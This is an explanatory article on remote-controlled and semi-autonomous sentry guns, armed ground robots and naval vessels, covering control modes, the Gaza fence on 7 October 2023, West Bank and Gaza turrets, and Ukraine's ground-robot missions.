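# Remote-controlled and semi-autonomous sentry guns, armoured ground vehicles and coastal naval vessels

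## What these machines are and how people control them

Sentry guns, uncrewed ground vehicles and uncrewed naval vessels are military machines that people control from somewhere else. A sentry gun is a weapon on a fixed mount, with sensors, that covers one area such as a stretch of border or the edge of an air base. An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) runs on wheels or tracks. A person drives it from a distance, or its own software does part of the driving. UGVs range from small carts to light armour (armoured vehicles lighter than a main battle tank). An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that sails on the surface without a crew. Many armed USVs patrol and fight in littoral (coastal) waters.

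The most obvious reason to build these machines is to keep soldiers out of danger. When Ukraine's military announced a competition for new ground robots, it said it aimed to automate the front line as far as possible and lower the risk to soldiers (Noone, 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*). *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that military planners also want machines that can keep watch for longer than people can and reach places where they would rather not send anyone. Planners expect to save money too, mainly by needing fewer soldiers, but this is the least certain benefit. One South Korean sentry gun in the survey reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander, for every gun. Whether such a gun reduces the number of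 soldiers needed depends on how many sentries it replaces and whether one operator can look after several guns at once.

### The working parts

A gun on a tower and a boat at sea both need sensors, a control link, a means of turning or travelling, a payload, a place for the operator to work, and software to connect them all.

A sentry gun typically has a daylight camera, a thermal camera that forms images from heat and so works in the dark, and a laser rangefinder to measure distance. Vehicles and boats usually add a satellite positioning receiver. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that most target-detection software looks for patterns by comparing the incoming image with stored examples, then reports whether it found a match. The software works from mathematical relationships in the image, so its mistakes do not resemble human ones. In one experiment they cite, researchers altered a photograph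 of a lion in a way people could not see, and software that had identified the original correctly labelled the altered version a library. Image recognition has improved considerably since then, but an operator who has learned to trust the software on ordinary images would still find it hard to notice such an error.

The control link is the radio, cable or satellite connection that carries pictures to the operator and commands back to the machine. Every link adds some latency, which is the time between an event at the machine and the operator's response reaching it, excluding the operator's reaction time. Every link can also fail, so designers have to decide the lost-link behaviour beforehand, such as whether the machine stops, returns or continues. Better links can change what a machine can be used for. Noone attributes the move from supply carts to armed robots in Ukraine largely to satellite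 internet terminals, which hold a connection far longer than conventional radios that an enemy can easily jam.

A sentry gun needs only motors to turn and tilt it, but a vehicle or vessel has to work out where it is and travel elsewhere. Much of what manufacturers called autonomous navigation in 2017 was waypoint following, in which a person enters a list of coordinates and the machine travels from one to the next. This works fairly well on open water, where there are few obstacles. Vehicles on land must deal with ditches, rubble and people, and according to Noone's 2026 account, even drones with the latest machine vision have trouble crossing the churned-up ground between the two armies in Ukraine.

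The payload may be a gun, missiles, an explosive charge or something other than a weapon. In Boulanin and Verbruggen's catalogue, 195 of the 381 military systems, most of them aircraft, were unarmed. Most UGVs in Ukraine look like flatbed trolleys on tracks, and they became known for carrying supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. A gun often sits on a remote weapon station, a powered mount with cameras that a person aims and fires from a screen.

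The operator station consists of a screen, hand controls and maps. It can be in a command post many kilometres from the machine, where the operator receives only what the sensors pick up and the link transmits. A sentry at a fence can hear a cough in the dark or ask the next sentry whether a patrol is due back, but a remote operator can do these things only if the system has been built to allow them.

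The software that turns sensor readings into action can be simple or elaborate. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the landmine as a simple example, since it follows a single rule and detonates if the weight on it falls between two values. More elaborate software holds a model of its surroundings and a goal, works out the likely consequences of several courses of action and picks the one that scores best. In both cases people write the instructions beforehand, but weapons differ in how much those instructions specify and in whether anyone can still intervene once the machine is running.

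### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a sentry gun covers a fence at night and a figure starts walking towards the fence. The steps that follow are called the engagement sequence: detecting the figure, tracking it, identifying it, deciding whether to fire, firing, checking the result and stopping. For each step, the designer has to choose whether a person carries it out, approves what the machine proposes, can interrupt the machine, or is not involved.

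A person could watch the thermal camera for warm shapes, but attention fades over a long night, so designers commonly use software to detect them and raise an alarm. Boulanin and Verbruggen considered the sentry guns of 2017 to be armed surveillance systems, because their autonomy served mainly to keep watch. Leaving detection to software is mostly harmless, but somebody has to set how strong a signal triggers the alarm. A low threshold gives the operator many false alarms from animals such as deer, while a high one can let a crawling man through, because no person judges the signals that the software filters out.

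**Tracking.** The software keeps the shape in the centre of the picture as it moves. The designer has to decide whether only the camera follows it or the barrel does too. A barrel already on target shortens the time between a decision and a shot, which helps in an attack but leaves less time to catch a misunderstanding. Letting the operator interrupt the tracking and swing the gun away is a simple safeguard.

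**Identifying.** A person the gun detects could be a raider, a smuggler, a farmer looking for a lost animal or a soldier from the gun's own side. The guns in the 2017 survey recognised people by heat and movement and could not tell a civilian from a combatant, although one could reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender. Better software may recognise a uniform, if the person is wearing one and the light is good enough, but it will have more trouble judging what the person intends to do. Users of the surveyed guns therefore had a human operator take over once the software had found someone. The designer still chooses what the operator sees. An operator shown only a picture has to identify the person, whereas one shown a box around the person labelled "hostile" is approving an identification the software has already made, which is easier to do without looking carefully.

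An operator can shout a warning through a loudspeaker on the mount, as a human guard probably would, and see how the person responds. That response may be the best available evidence of whether the person is a threat. A synthetic voice can give the warning instead, but software may then also have to interpret the reply, or the lack of one from someone who is deaf or does not know the language.

There are four ways to control the decision to fire, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing. In the first, the operator aims and pulls the trigger, and in the second, the software selects a possible target but needs the operator's approval to fire. Neither gun fires if the operator does nothing. In the third, the software gives a warning before firing, and the gun fires unless the operator interrupts. In the fourth, no operator is watching, and the gun fires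 when a figure meets conditions that somebody set days earlier. An operator may do nothing because of doubt, sleep, a second alarm on another screen or a broken link. If a designer replaces approval with interruption, the gun will fire in all of these cases.

After a person decides to fire, software may keep the weapon aimed and choose when to shoot. The person targeted may drop to their knees to surrender before the shot, so the designer needs to decide whether the operator can cancel it, and until what point.

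**Checking and stopping.** The figure is now lying on the ground, and on a thermal image a wounded man and a man taking cover can look much the same. If each approval covers only one burst, the gun stops and a person has to decide whether to fire again. If the approval lasts until somebody cancels it, the gun may keep firing at a person who can no longer fight. People discussing the decision to shoot can easily overlook this second decision, which is of the same kind.

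### What the terms mean

Remote control means that a person continuously drives, steers or aims the machine through the control link. A semi-autonomous weapon may detect, track and aim by itself but engages only targets that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. A human is "in the loop" if the machine needs a person's approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if it acts unless a person stops it. Some writers also use "out of the loop" for cases where nobody is in a position to stop the machine.

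The two vocabularies overlap but do not match exactly. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision. A gun with an attentive human supervisor can therefore still be an autonomous weapon, as it can under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). People who hear that a weapon has "human oversight" may well assume that it is not autonomous.

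Much also depends on what "selected" means. An operator may select a group of targets, and Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that sets out to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is hard to say whether a person or the software selected those tanks. The same problem arises if the figure at the fence ducks behind a wall and somebody else comes out.

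Hardware alone doesn't show whether a weapon is semi-autonomous. The article describes weapons that could carry out a whole attack alone but whose users leave the final decision to a person. The manufacturer of one South Korean sentry gun offers it with three modes: in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop. The gun is semi-autonomous as long as its owner keeps it in the first mode, but that current policy tells us little about how the owner would use it in a crisis.

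Boulanin and Verbruggen argue for judging autonomy one function at a time rather than for the whole machine. An armoured uncrewed ground vehicle on a supply road, for example, may follow its waypoints with nobody steering. It may also carry an active protection system, which detects incoming missiles and shoots them down close to the vehicle. No person can approve those shots in time. By one estimate they cite, a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. The machine gun on the same vehicle may still need an operator to pick a target and fire. Calling the vehicle "autonomous" or "remote-controlled" would therefore be wrong about at least one of these functions. How a function is controlled can also change during a mission. Published details of one Israeli protection system suggest that, on an uncrewed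 vehicle, it shuts down when contact with the operator fails, even though it needs no operator to work.

Their figures fit the idea that designers automate movement more readily than targeting. Of the 336 systems in the dataset that could move, 277 had some autonomous movement, while 154 of all 381 systems used autonomy for some part of targeting, often a step well short of firing. The dataset is from 2017 and leans heavily towards aircraft, so the proportions for land vehicles and boats today could be quite different. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called defining levels of autonomy a waste of time and money, since people supervise every system to some degree. That is true, but which steps they supervise matters a great deal to someone approaching a guarded fence.

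### From explosive carts to gun robots

People have steered weapons from a distance since the First World War, when the French army used the Schneider Crocodile, a small tracked carrier for explosives. Germany built explosive motor boats that trailed 20 kilometres of control wire, while an aircraft overhead radioed steering directions to the control station. One of them damaged HMS Erebus in October 1917, according to the history site Standing Well Back. The Royal Navy tried boats that aircraft steered by wireless, and in 1921 one of its committees called such control "definitely accomplished", according to WW1 Britain's Surviving Vessels. In the 1930s the Soviet Union built tanks that a crew in a second tank drove by radio from up to 1,500 metres away. Germany made the most use of such vehicles in the Second World War, with 1,181 radio-controlled B.IV demolition vehicles and 7,579 Goliaths,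 small tracked mines on a cable, by HistoryNet's count. The Goliath's operator steered with a joystick through two strands of the cable and detonated the mine through a third, according to another HistoryNet article. The Goliath had no camera, so the operator had to keep both vehicle and target in sight. The cable was only about 600 metres long, and in Warsaw in 1944 resistance fighters crawled through the ruins to cut it. After the war British and Israeli engineers led the work on remote-controlled bomb-disposal vehicles. The American army had no robots of that general type in Iraq at the invasion, 150 by the end of 2004 and about 12,000 by the end of 2008, according to Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War*. Three that reached Iraq in 2007, of a model called SWORDS, carried machine guns, which a soldier fired from a terminal. Their obvious use was to go round corners and into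 buildings ahead of the troops, as Magnuson recalls in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*. But senior officers worried about safety, partly because of "involuntary movements", according to the magazine item *Gun-toting robots*. The army put all three behind sandbags and ordered their users to keep them in fixed positions, so in practice they became sentry guns.

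## Fixed sentry guns on borders and defended positions

While the American army kept its three armed robots behind sandbags, South Korea, Israel and the United States were developing guns for similar fixed positions. StrategyPage's *Robots Take Over the Danger Zone* (2007) described plans to place them on South Korea's border with North Korea, on the edge of Gaza and at American bases in Iraq and Afghanistan. In all three plans, software would search the camera pictures for people and alert an operator, who would decide whether to shoot.

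### How a row of guns covers a line

A fixed sentry gun can cover only the ground its sensors and bullets can reach, and the two ranges usually differ. The Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DODAAM, can supposedly detect and lock on to a person at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. Its standard weapon is a 12.7 mm machine gun. According to StrategyPage, a gun of that calibre on an Israeli turret has an effective range of about 1,500 metres. At night, an operator might therefore see someone approaching 700 metres before they come within effective range. A person walking at 5 kilometres an hour takes about eight minutes to cover that distance, which gives the operator time to look carefully and call a commander.

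The operator has much less time if people move quickly or the ground gives them cover. A runner at 15 kilometres an hour covers the last 1,500 metres in six minutes, and a motorcyclist at 60 kilometres an hour covers them in 90 seconds. If an orchard hides them until they are 300 metres away, the runner arrives in 72 seconds and the motorcyclist in 18. An operator using the same gun can therefore have plenty of time in open desert but hardly any at the edge of a town.

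StrategyPage estimated that a border would need one turret per kilometre of fence for the fields of fire to overlap. If one gun fails, the guns on either side of it are two kilometres apart and can still cover the fence between them. If two neighbouring guns fail, the middle of the gap is 1,500 metres from the nearest working guns, right at the limit of their range. A third failure in the same row leaves about a kilometre of fence uncovered. A fence can apparently lose isolated guns without much harm. This arithmetic assumes that guns fail separately, but guns that share a power supply, a communications tower or a control room can all stop at once.

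Fixed sentry guns are also easy to find and shoot at. StrategyPage warned that if the sensors missed approaching attackers, the attackers could destroy the gun and many of the sensors. It considered this exposure the main reason for using such guns, presumably because a soldier would otherwise be exposed.

Because the post is fixed, engineers can connect it to the control room by cable, which an enemy cannot jam from a distance. The operator can sit well back from the line. On the Gaza border, the towers send pictures and other data to monitoring centres inside Israel, including one near Re'im, according to PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, a documentary made with The Washington Post.

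South Korea's SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech both let the operator give a spoken warning, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, but soldiers at the Gaza fence usually warned people with gunfire. Rotem Horowitz, who spent two years monitoring the camera feeds at Re'im, told PBS that soldiers had to see a weapon and a threat clearly before they could act against someone. When people merely came close to the fence, the soldiers would fire near them to scare them away. People can understand warning shots whatever language they speak, but the operator has to aim a heavy machine gun close to a person through a screen without hitting them.

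### South Korea's two guns and Israel's Sentry Tech

Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models of robotic sentry gun when they made their survey in 2017.

| Gun | Maker | Development completed | Reported use | Status in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | Samsung, South Korea | 2006 | South Korean army, on trial in Afghanistan and Iraq | Retired |
| Sentry Tech | Rafael, Israel | 2007 | Israeli army, Gaza border | In use |
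| Super aEgis II | DODAAM, South Korea | 2010 | Air bases and infrastructure in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates | In use |

South Korea funded the development of its guns for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip of land that separates it from North Korea. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that neither gun ever stood there, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons inside the zone. Yet they cite a 2010 article from the military newspaper Stars and Stripes headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, a 2022 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, also lists South Korea's border among the places where armies have used remote-controlled guns. Both versions could be true if the guns stood just outside the zone's southern edge, where a gun with enough range could still cover part of the zone.

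Writers on military robots have also disagreed about whether the SGR-A1 could fire without a person, and some describe an automatic mode. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the gun could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control. A year after Samsung finished the gun, StrategyPage likewise wrote that a human had to pull the trigger on turrets of this type, although in theory software could do it. Neither source describes a test. The SGR-A1's reported ability to recognise a surrender leaves some doubt about whether it always needed an operator. A gun that fires unaided would need this ability, whereas an operator can see raised arms on the screen, though perhaps not easily at night.

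The disagreement may partly be about what it means to say the gun "could" fire without an operator. Once software can find a person and keep the barrel pointed at them, making the gun fire by itself takes little extra engineering. Samsung might have built hardware capable of this but supplied soldiers with a version that was not. The evidence suggests that an operator fired the SGR-A1 whenever the army used it, but does not show whether Samsung could have enabled it to fire by itself.

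There is less doubt about the Super aEgis II, because DODAAM has described its original design openly. The company built the gun to carry out the whole engagement sequence unaided, including questioning and warning people through a speech interface. DODAAM says it added the gun's three control modes because prospective customers worried that the gun might make mistakes and asked for safeguards. In the human-in-the-loop mode, the operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate command to fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a 2015 BBC article for this account and for DODAAM's statement that all its users had chosen the in-the-loop mode.

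This account comes from the manufacturer, but it is plausible and not especially flattering. The customers had good reason to worry, since the gun recognised people mainly by their heat and movement. It could reportedly also sense explosives under a person's clothes, and DODAAM was said to be working on software that would recognise uniforms. Neither feature would do much to protect a maintenance worker who entered the wrong part of an air base by mistake. Buyers asked for the safeguard, and they can also change the setting. It is unclear whether any have done so, or where the gun is in use today.

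Boulanin and Verbruggen do not give the time from alarm to shot for any of the three guns, but the machinery probably accounts for little of it. The Super aEgis II turns at 60 degrees a second, so it can face the opposite direction in three seconds, and typing a password takes a few more. Reaching a commander and explaining what is on the screen could easily take longer than everything else combined.

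### The Gaza fence on 7 October 2023

Sentry Tech is the only one of the three guns with a public record from a large battle, in which it performed badly. It entered Israeli service in 2008, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*. Israelis nicknamed it Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees-fires". Each tower carries a remote weapon station with a .50-calibre (12.7 mm) machine gun. PBS reports that the towers stood every few hundred yards along a 40-mile barrier, so their fields of fire overlapped much more than StrategyPage had thought necessary. Separate surveillance towers could detect people almost six miles away, according to their manufacturer. Seven balloons also carried cameras, but three were out of service on the morning of the battle.

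Hamas began firing rockets at about 6:30 and, at the same time, began disabling surveillance along the fence. Its fighters carried satellite images with the important structures marked. Small drones dropped explosives on a surveillance tower near Be'eri and, in two separate attacks, on the camera and gun of a Sentry Tech tower near Kfar Aza. The journalists verified videos of attacks on at least two gun towers, and other footage shows fighters hitting towers with rocket-propelled grenades and gunfire. In *The October 7 Hamas attack*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute, Carchidi (2023) adds that drones hit the generators of communications towers, that snipers fired at cameras and at the guns' exposed ammunition boxes, and that Hamas jammed communications from a regional army headquarters.

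Video from a tower near Kissufim shows that at least one gun did fire, shooting at a group of fighters as they approached the fence. In radio traffic that PBS plays just before this footage, a soldier reports 12 people running towards the fence and two motorcycles, and says "We need an answer." At those speeds, an operator would have had perhaps a minute or two to get an answer. Elsewhere the fighters blew holes in the barrier within minutes. Early reports put the number of breaches at about 30, but the army's investigation later found 114, through which some 5,500 people entered Israel, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*.

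Sources disagree about how much of this the drones achieved. *Hamas’ cheap, makeshift drones are outsmarting Israel’s high-tech military* (Newman) reports that drones costing as little as $6,500 knocked out cameras, communications and remote-controlled guns. Middle East Eye says that they disabled the guns "with ease". But *How the Israeli Air Force was caught completely off guard by Hamas* (Ilnai, 2025) quotes an unnamed source who says that Hamas's "suicide drones", sent to destroy the defences along the fence, caused no significant damage.

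The accounts may describe different drones. A suicide drone explodes on hitting its target, while the drones in the videos hover over a tower and drop something on it. Newman counts 35 attack drones of one Hamas model in the opening salvo, apart from the modified commercial drones, and JNS gives the army's total as 57 drones of all kinds. The suicide drones could therefore have failed while the hovering ones succeeded. Israel National News' *October 7 invasion*, reporting on the army's investigation, says that drones disabled observation systems. This is good evidence that drones disabled the cameras, but weaker evidence that they disabled the guns. PBS found it hard to tell from the videos how badly the towers were damaged, so the footage doesn't fully support the phrase "with ease".

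Hamas may not have needed to destroy many guns. Dany Tirza, a retired colonel who once ran the fence administration, told PBS that the command system for the whole area depended on one control system, and that the attackers cut it. If he is right, the spacing of the towers hardly mattered, because an operator who has lost the picture from a gun cannot use it even if it is undamaged. The loss also affected helicopters, which Tirza said arrived but could not shoot because they needed somebody on the ground to tell them who was who.

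Remote control had moved the soldiers at the screens away from the guns, but they were also within the attackers' reach. Some of the army's spotters worked at Nahal Oz, a base close to the fence. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that 162 soldiers were there that Saturday, about half the usual weekday number. Only 81 of them were combat soldiers. In an account of the fighting at one outpost, Israel National News reports that the attackers took seven female observers to Gaza.

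Carchidi argues that all this was a failure of human strategy. The sensors and guns did what their designers intended, but the army had thinned out its troops on the border because it trusted the equipment, and it had no adequate backup when Hamas went round or through it. Tirza similarly says that the fence was meant to stop one, two or three people, not an army. This seems mostly right, but strategy and technology are hard to separate here. A system in which one cut can disable many guns has a technical fault, even if every camera worked perfectly until a grenade landed on it.

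The lack of a defence against drones made matters worse. Sentrycs, an Israeli company, had a counter-drone system on the border that was a few days away from its final tests. One of its vice presidents told Newman that it "could have been a game-changer", though the company has a commercial interest in that view.

Guns that stop firing when they lose contact leave the villages behind the fence in danger. Letting them fire by themselves might have kept some guns shooting on 7 October, but it would not have helped a tower whose camera was on fire. On every other day, a broken cable would have put anyone nearby at risk, such as a farmer who had wandered up to the fence. Separate control routes and more soldiers close behind the fence would have dealt with more of what went wrong. They would also have cost more, and needing fewer soldiers was part of the guns' appeal.

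### Guns over the West Bank and Gaza

A year before the attack, the army had begun testing a different remote-controlled gun in the West Bank. It put twin turrets on a guard tower above the Al Arub refugee camp and another system at a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron. The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022) describes the Hebron system, based on reporting by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. The guns, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The army told the Associated Press that it was still testing the system and would use only "nonlethal" ammunition, according to the Los Angeles Times.

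Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, said that there was always "a man in the loop". A soldier inside the guard tower chooses the target and the ammunition, and can lock the turret on to a particular part of a person's body. The software tracks the target and releases the shot only after allowing for wind, distance and speed. Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old resident of the camp, told Euronews (2022) that a soldier "presses a button or something and it fires by itself". The two accounts fit together quite well, because the soldier selects the target and the software times the shot, but only the second step is visible from the street. This division of tasks would make the gun a semi-autonomous weapon.

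The army said that more accurate fire would spare bystanders, that soldiers could aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body, and that the system made soldiers easier to supervise. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper working at a Washington think tank, agreed that better aim and the absence of emotion could reduce violence. He also thought that, without international norms, such systems would eventually use deadly force.

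Residents told the Associated Press that the turrets fired without warning and had repeatedly covered the hillside in gas. A shopkeeper said that people had learned to keep their doors and windows shut. Accurate aim offers little reassurance when the turrets fire gas, because it drifts to people who were not targeted. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, said that people feared the turrets could be misused or hacked with nobody held accountable, and that they resented being test subjects for Israeli companies. The Israeli rights group B'Tselem pointed out that sponge-tipped bullets can kill.

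On 15 December 2024, Israeli Army Radio reported that the military would bring its lethal Sentry Tech guns to the West Bank, the first time it would use the system outside the Gaza border. According to Middle East Eye, the army planned to place dozens of towers at settlement entrances and other control points, under the 636 Reconnaissance Unit, to prevent armed attacks and infiltration into settlements. Manufacture had already begun. *Israel plans to deploy automated weapon systems in the West Bank* (2024), by the Palestinian news agency WAFA, described the purpose as restricting movement. It is unclear whether the army has installed any of these guns since.

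The towers would operate in different conditions there. On the Gaza border, the army did not want anyone near the fence, so soldiers could treat the approach itself as a warning sign. People pass a checkpoint or the entrance to a settlement every day on ordinary business, and the operator would have to pick out an attacker among them at short range, with much less time than a long, empty field of view allows. Rules written for a closed border would need to change before they suited a road junction.

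The Israeli army has put guns on cranes in Gaza, according to several reports from the summer of 2026. Carroll (2026), in *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans*, describes remotely operated machine guns on cranes about 30 metres tall, which a journalist in Gaza says appeared around mid-June. The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel* reports that the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights counted 23 crane locations behind the "yellow line", which separates the part of Gaza under Israeli occupation from the rest. A gun at that height can fire over walls and rubble that would block the view from an ordinary tower, and can reach many more people.

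Unicef said that a shot from one of these guns hit a 12-year-old girl in the chest in her tent. The journalist, Tamer Nahed, wrote that the cranes fire "randomly and almost continuously" at tents and streets and that they had killed three people in one week, including a girl of five. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights' *Ongoing Genocide in Gaza* (2026) calls the guns permanent instruments for firing on civilians. These accounts come from a United Nations agency, a reporter living within range of the guns and a rights group, and only the army could say what its operators saw and what orders they had. But if the guns are remotely operated, as Carroll writes, then a soldier controlled the one that hit the girl in the tent. A human operator protects civilians only as far as the operator can see who they are and has orders not to shoot them.

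### Turrets on Ukrainian positions

Ukrainian turrets are smaller and easier to move. In July 2026 the Ukrainian company Roboneers presented the Shablya K-2, a remote weapon station that holds two AK-74 assault rifles, according to the Ukrainian news report *Roboneers представила турель "ШАБЛЯ К-2" із двома автоматами АК-74* (24 Канал, 2026). It can defend a position or cover infantry at short range without a gunner at the weapon. The operator has a wide-angle camera for finding targets, a narrow-angle one for aiming and a thermal camera for darkness and poor visibility.

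The operator can fire the left rifle, the right one or both. Roboneers says the second rifle greatly increases the density of fire, which almost doubles, according to the news report. It could also keep the position firing if the first rifle jams or runs out of ammunition, until someone can safely reach the turret. The company has not disclosed how accurate the turret is, how steady it stays while firing or how long the rifles last, so the turret's value in combat is hard to judge.

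The turret's control links and power sources suit a front line where equipment breaks and positions change. An operator can control it through a cable or through Starlink, the satellite internet service. It can draw power from a ground robot, its own backup battery or an external battery, so it can keep working when a generator fails if the batteries are charged. Soldiers can also carry it to a new position, which makes it harder for an enemy to prepare the sort of annotated map that Hamas fighters carried to the Gaza fence. Roboneers designed the turret to fit on a ground robot as well, so a unit can drive it to where it is needed. However, its rifle covers far less ground than a heavy machine gun on a tower, so the turret has to stand closer to the enemy.

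## Armed and armoured ground vehicles

A photograph published with Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* shows a Shablya turret with an automatic grenade launcher on a small vehicle, the Lynx Pro, at a Ukrainian exhibition in 2025. Armed UGVs have to travel over the ground to reach their positions, and many of their problems occur before they fire.

Most of the evidence about these vehicles in combat comes from Ukraine. The units that drive them and the companies that sell them supply most of the figures.

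### From explosive carriers to cannon

The smallest armed vehicles carry only explosives. Tamar Jacoby, reporting for Washington Monthly (2026), spent a night with NC13, the strike-robot company of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, as it sent out three. Each was about three feet long and two feet tall, moved at a fast walking pace and carried enough explosive to destroy a small building. They did the same job as the Goliath, but NC13's operators drove them by camera and satellite link towards a bunker about 50 kilometres away. These vehicles make a one-way trip, so their batteries only have to last until they arrive.

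Supply carts are much more common. NC13's officers told Jacoby that the first ones, in spring 2024, were about the size of a garden cart. Heavy models now carry up to 500 kilograms over tens of kilometres of rough ground, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s robot army is exploding in size* (2026). They take food, water, ammunition and timber for bunkers forward, and bring back the wounded and the dead. Bidochko (2026) writes in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that UGVs in Ukraine typically travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour.

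Mounting a gun on a similar chassis makes a combat vehicle. The Droid TW 12.7, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid, carries a 12.7 mm Browning machine gun. According to Ukrainska Pravda, units favour the Browning for its range and because Ukraine's partners keep sending ammunition for it. Other vehicles carry automatic grenade launchers, which can fire over cover at people outside the gun's line of sight. The American Mk 19 launcher weighs 35 kilograms, and its recoil can destabilise a light vehicle. NC13's commander, known as Makar, says no launcher module on the market can compensate for the vibration of firing on the move, so the vehicle has to stop to shoot.

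UGVs are cheap by military standards. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*, the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska puts the price of UGVs in general at $10,000 to $30,000. One with a cannon presumably costs much more.

| Type | Example | Size or payload | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive carrier | NC13's carrier, made by Spextr | About 0.9 m long and 0.6 m tall | Explosive charge |
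| Supply and evacuation cart | Heavy cargo models | Up to 500 kg | None |
| Gun platform | T-700 Browning | 700 kg | 12.7 mm and 7.62 mm machine guns |
| Cannon carrier | Vatag | Up to 2 tonnes | 25 mm cannon |

On the gun platforms that Ukrainska Pravda describes, software detects movement and heat, tracks the target and alerts the operator, who controls the firing. The Wolly 40, a grenade-launcher module, may work differently. Makar says an operator can mark the boundaries of a wood, and if infantry are moving there the turret will "independently engage targets" across it. He may mean only that the turret works through a pattern of fire after the operator has decided to shoot. If the software also determines whether anyone is moving in the wood, then it selects the people to fire at within the area the operator marked.

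### Missions and purchases

Ukrainian ground robots carried out 2,931 missions in November 2025, according to the government's defence-technology organisation Brave1, cited in Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026). The monthly total passed 9,000 in March 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026). It reached 25,143 in August, according to the ministry's figure in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, and was 31,769 in November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026).

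Missions rose by half between June and August but by only about a quarter between August and November. Autumn mud may have limited the vehicles' use, or units may have run short of trained operators.

It is not entirely clear which missions the ministry counts. In March it described them as "combat and logistical", and in December as logistics and evacuation, yet it gave practically the same figure for January both times, about 7,500. Only the label seems to have changed, so subtracting one series from the other would not give the number of combat missions. Bidochko explains that verified missions earn units points they can exchange for equipment. This gives units a reason to record every trip, so some of the early growth could reflect better record-keeping.

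By every account, combat makes up a small share of ground-robot missions. Bidochko reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade about 95 per cent of ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat, with the rest including jobs such as laying mines. If the same share held across the army, its robots would have carried out roughly 600 combat tasks in November. The true number is probably lower, because this brigade has a specialised strike company and most units do not. The manufacturer Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 vehicles, says that "a very small number" are in combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). Tencore adds that combat missions are increasing every month.

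Ukraine bought nearly 15,000 UGVs in 2025, by Ukrainska Pravda's count. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the military to field at least 50,000 that year, according to the Milwaukee Independent (2026). Ihor Shmyryov, who heads Brave1's ground-robot department, said that contracts for the first half of the year would cover 25,000 and that he expected to exceed the target.

These plans look large relative to the number of missions. If deliveries had kept pace with the target, the army would have received about 46,000 vehicles by the end of November. Its robots completed 203,019 missions in that time, which would be between four and five for each new vehicle. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a Ukrainian soldier who said his unit had sent a single Termit cart out 18 times in a month. Either most vehicles do not last long, or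 many are waiting in depots and workshops, or deliveries are well behind the contracts.

Some of the vehicles are probably waiting for parts. Ukraine has around 270 manufacturers and 550 models of these vehicles, according to Shmyryov in The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026). In the same article, Ivan Halenko, a Ukrainian officer, complains that the models have different motors, power connectors and even nuts and bolts. A unit with two broken vehicles from different makers may not be able to combine them into one that works.

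### One machine gun at a crossroads

In the best-known defence by a ground robot, NC13 used a Droid TW 12.7 for 45 days to cover a crossroads in eastern Ukraine in place of an infantry team. A spokesperson for the Third Army Corps, to which the 3rd Assault Brigade belongs, told Washington Technology that aerial drones watched the area and reported movement, and that the operator fired the machine gun once someone had confirmed a threat. The spokesperson said that the robot disrupted every attempted breakthrough and that no Ukrainian died.

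Accounts that describe the robot as holding the position omit some of what made this possible. It moved forward each day and withdrew to a covered place each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. It also needed maintenance and more ammunition every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026), which would mean about 22 crew visits over the 45 days. The robot covered the crossroads with fire by day, aerial drones found its targets, and people serviced it nearby. At night the crossroads was apparently empty, though the drones may have kept watching it.

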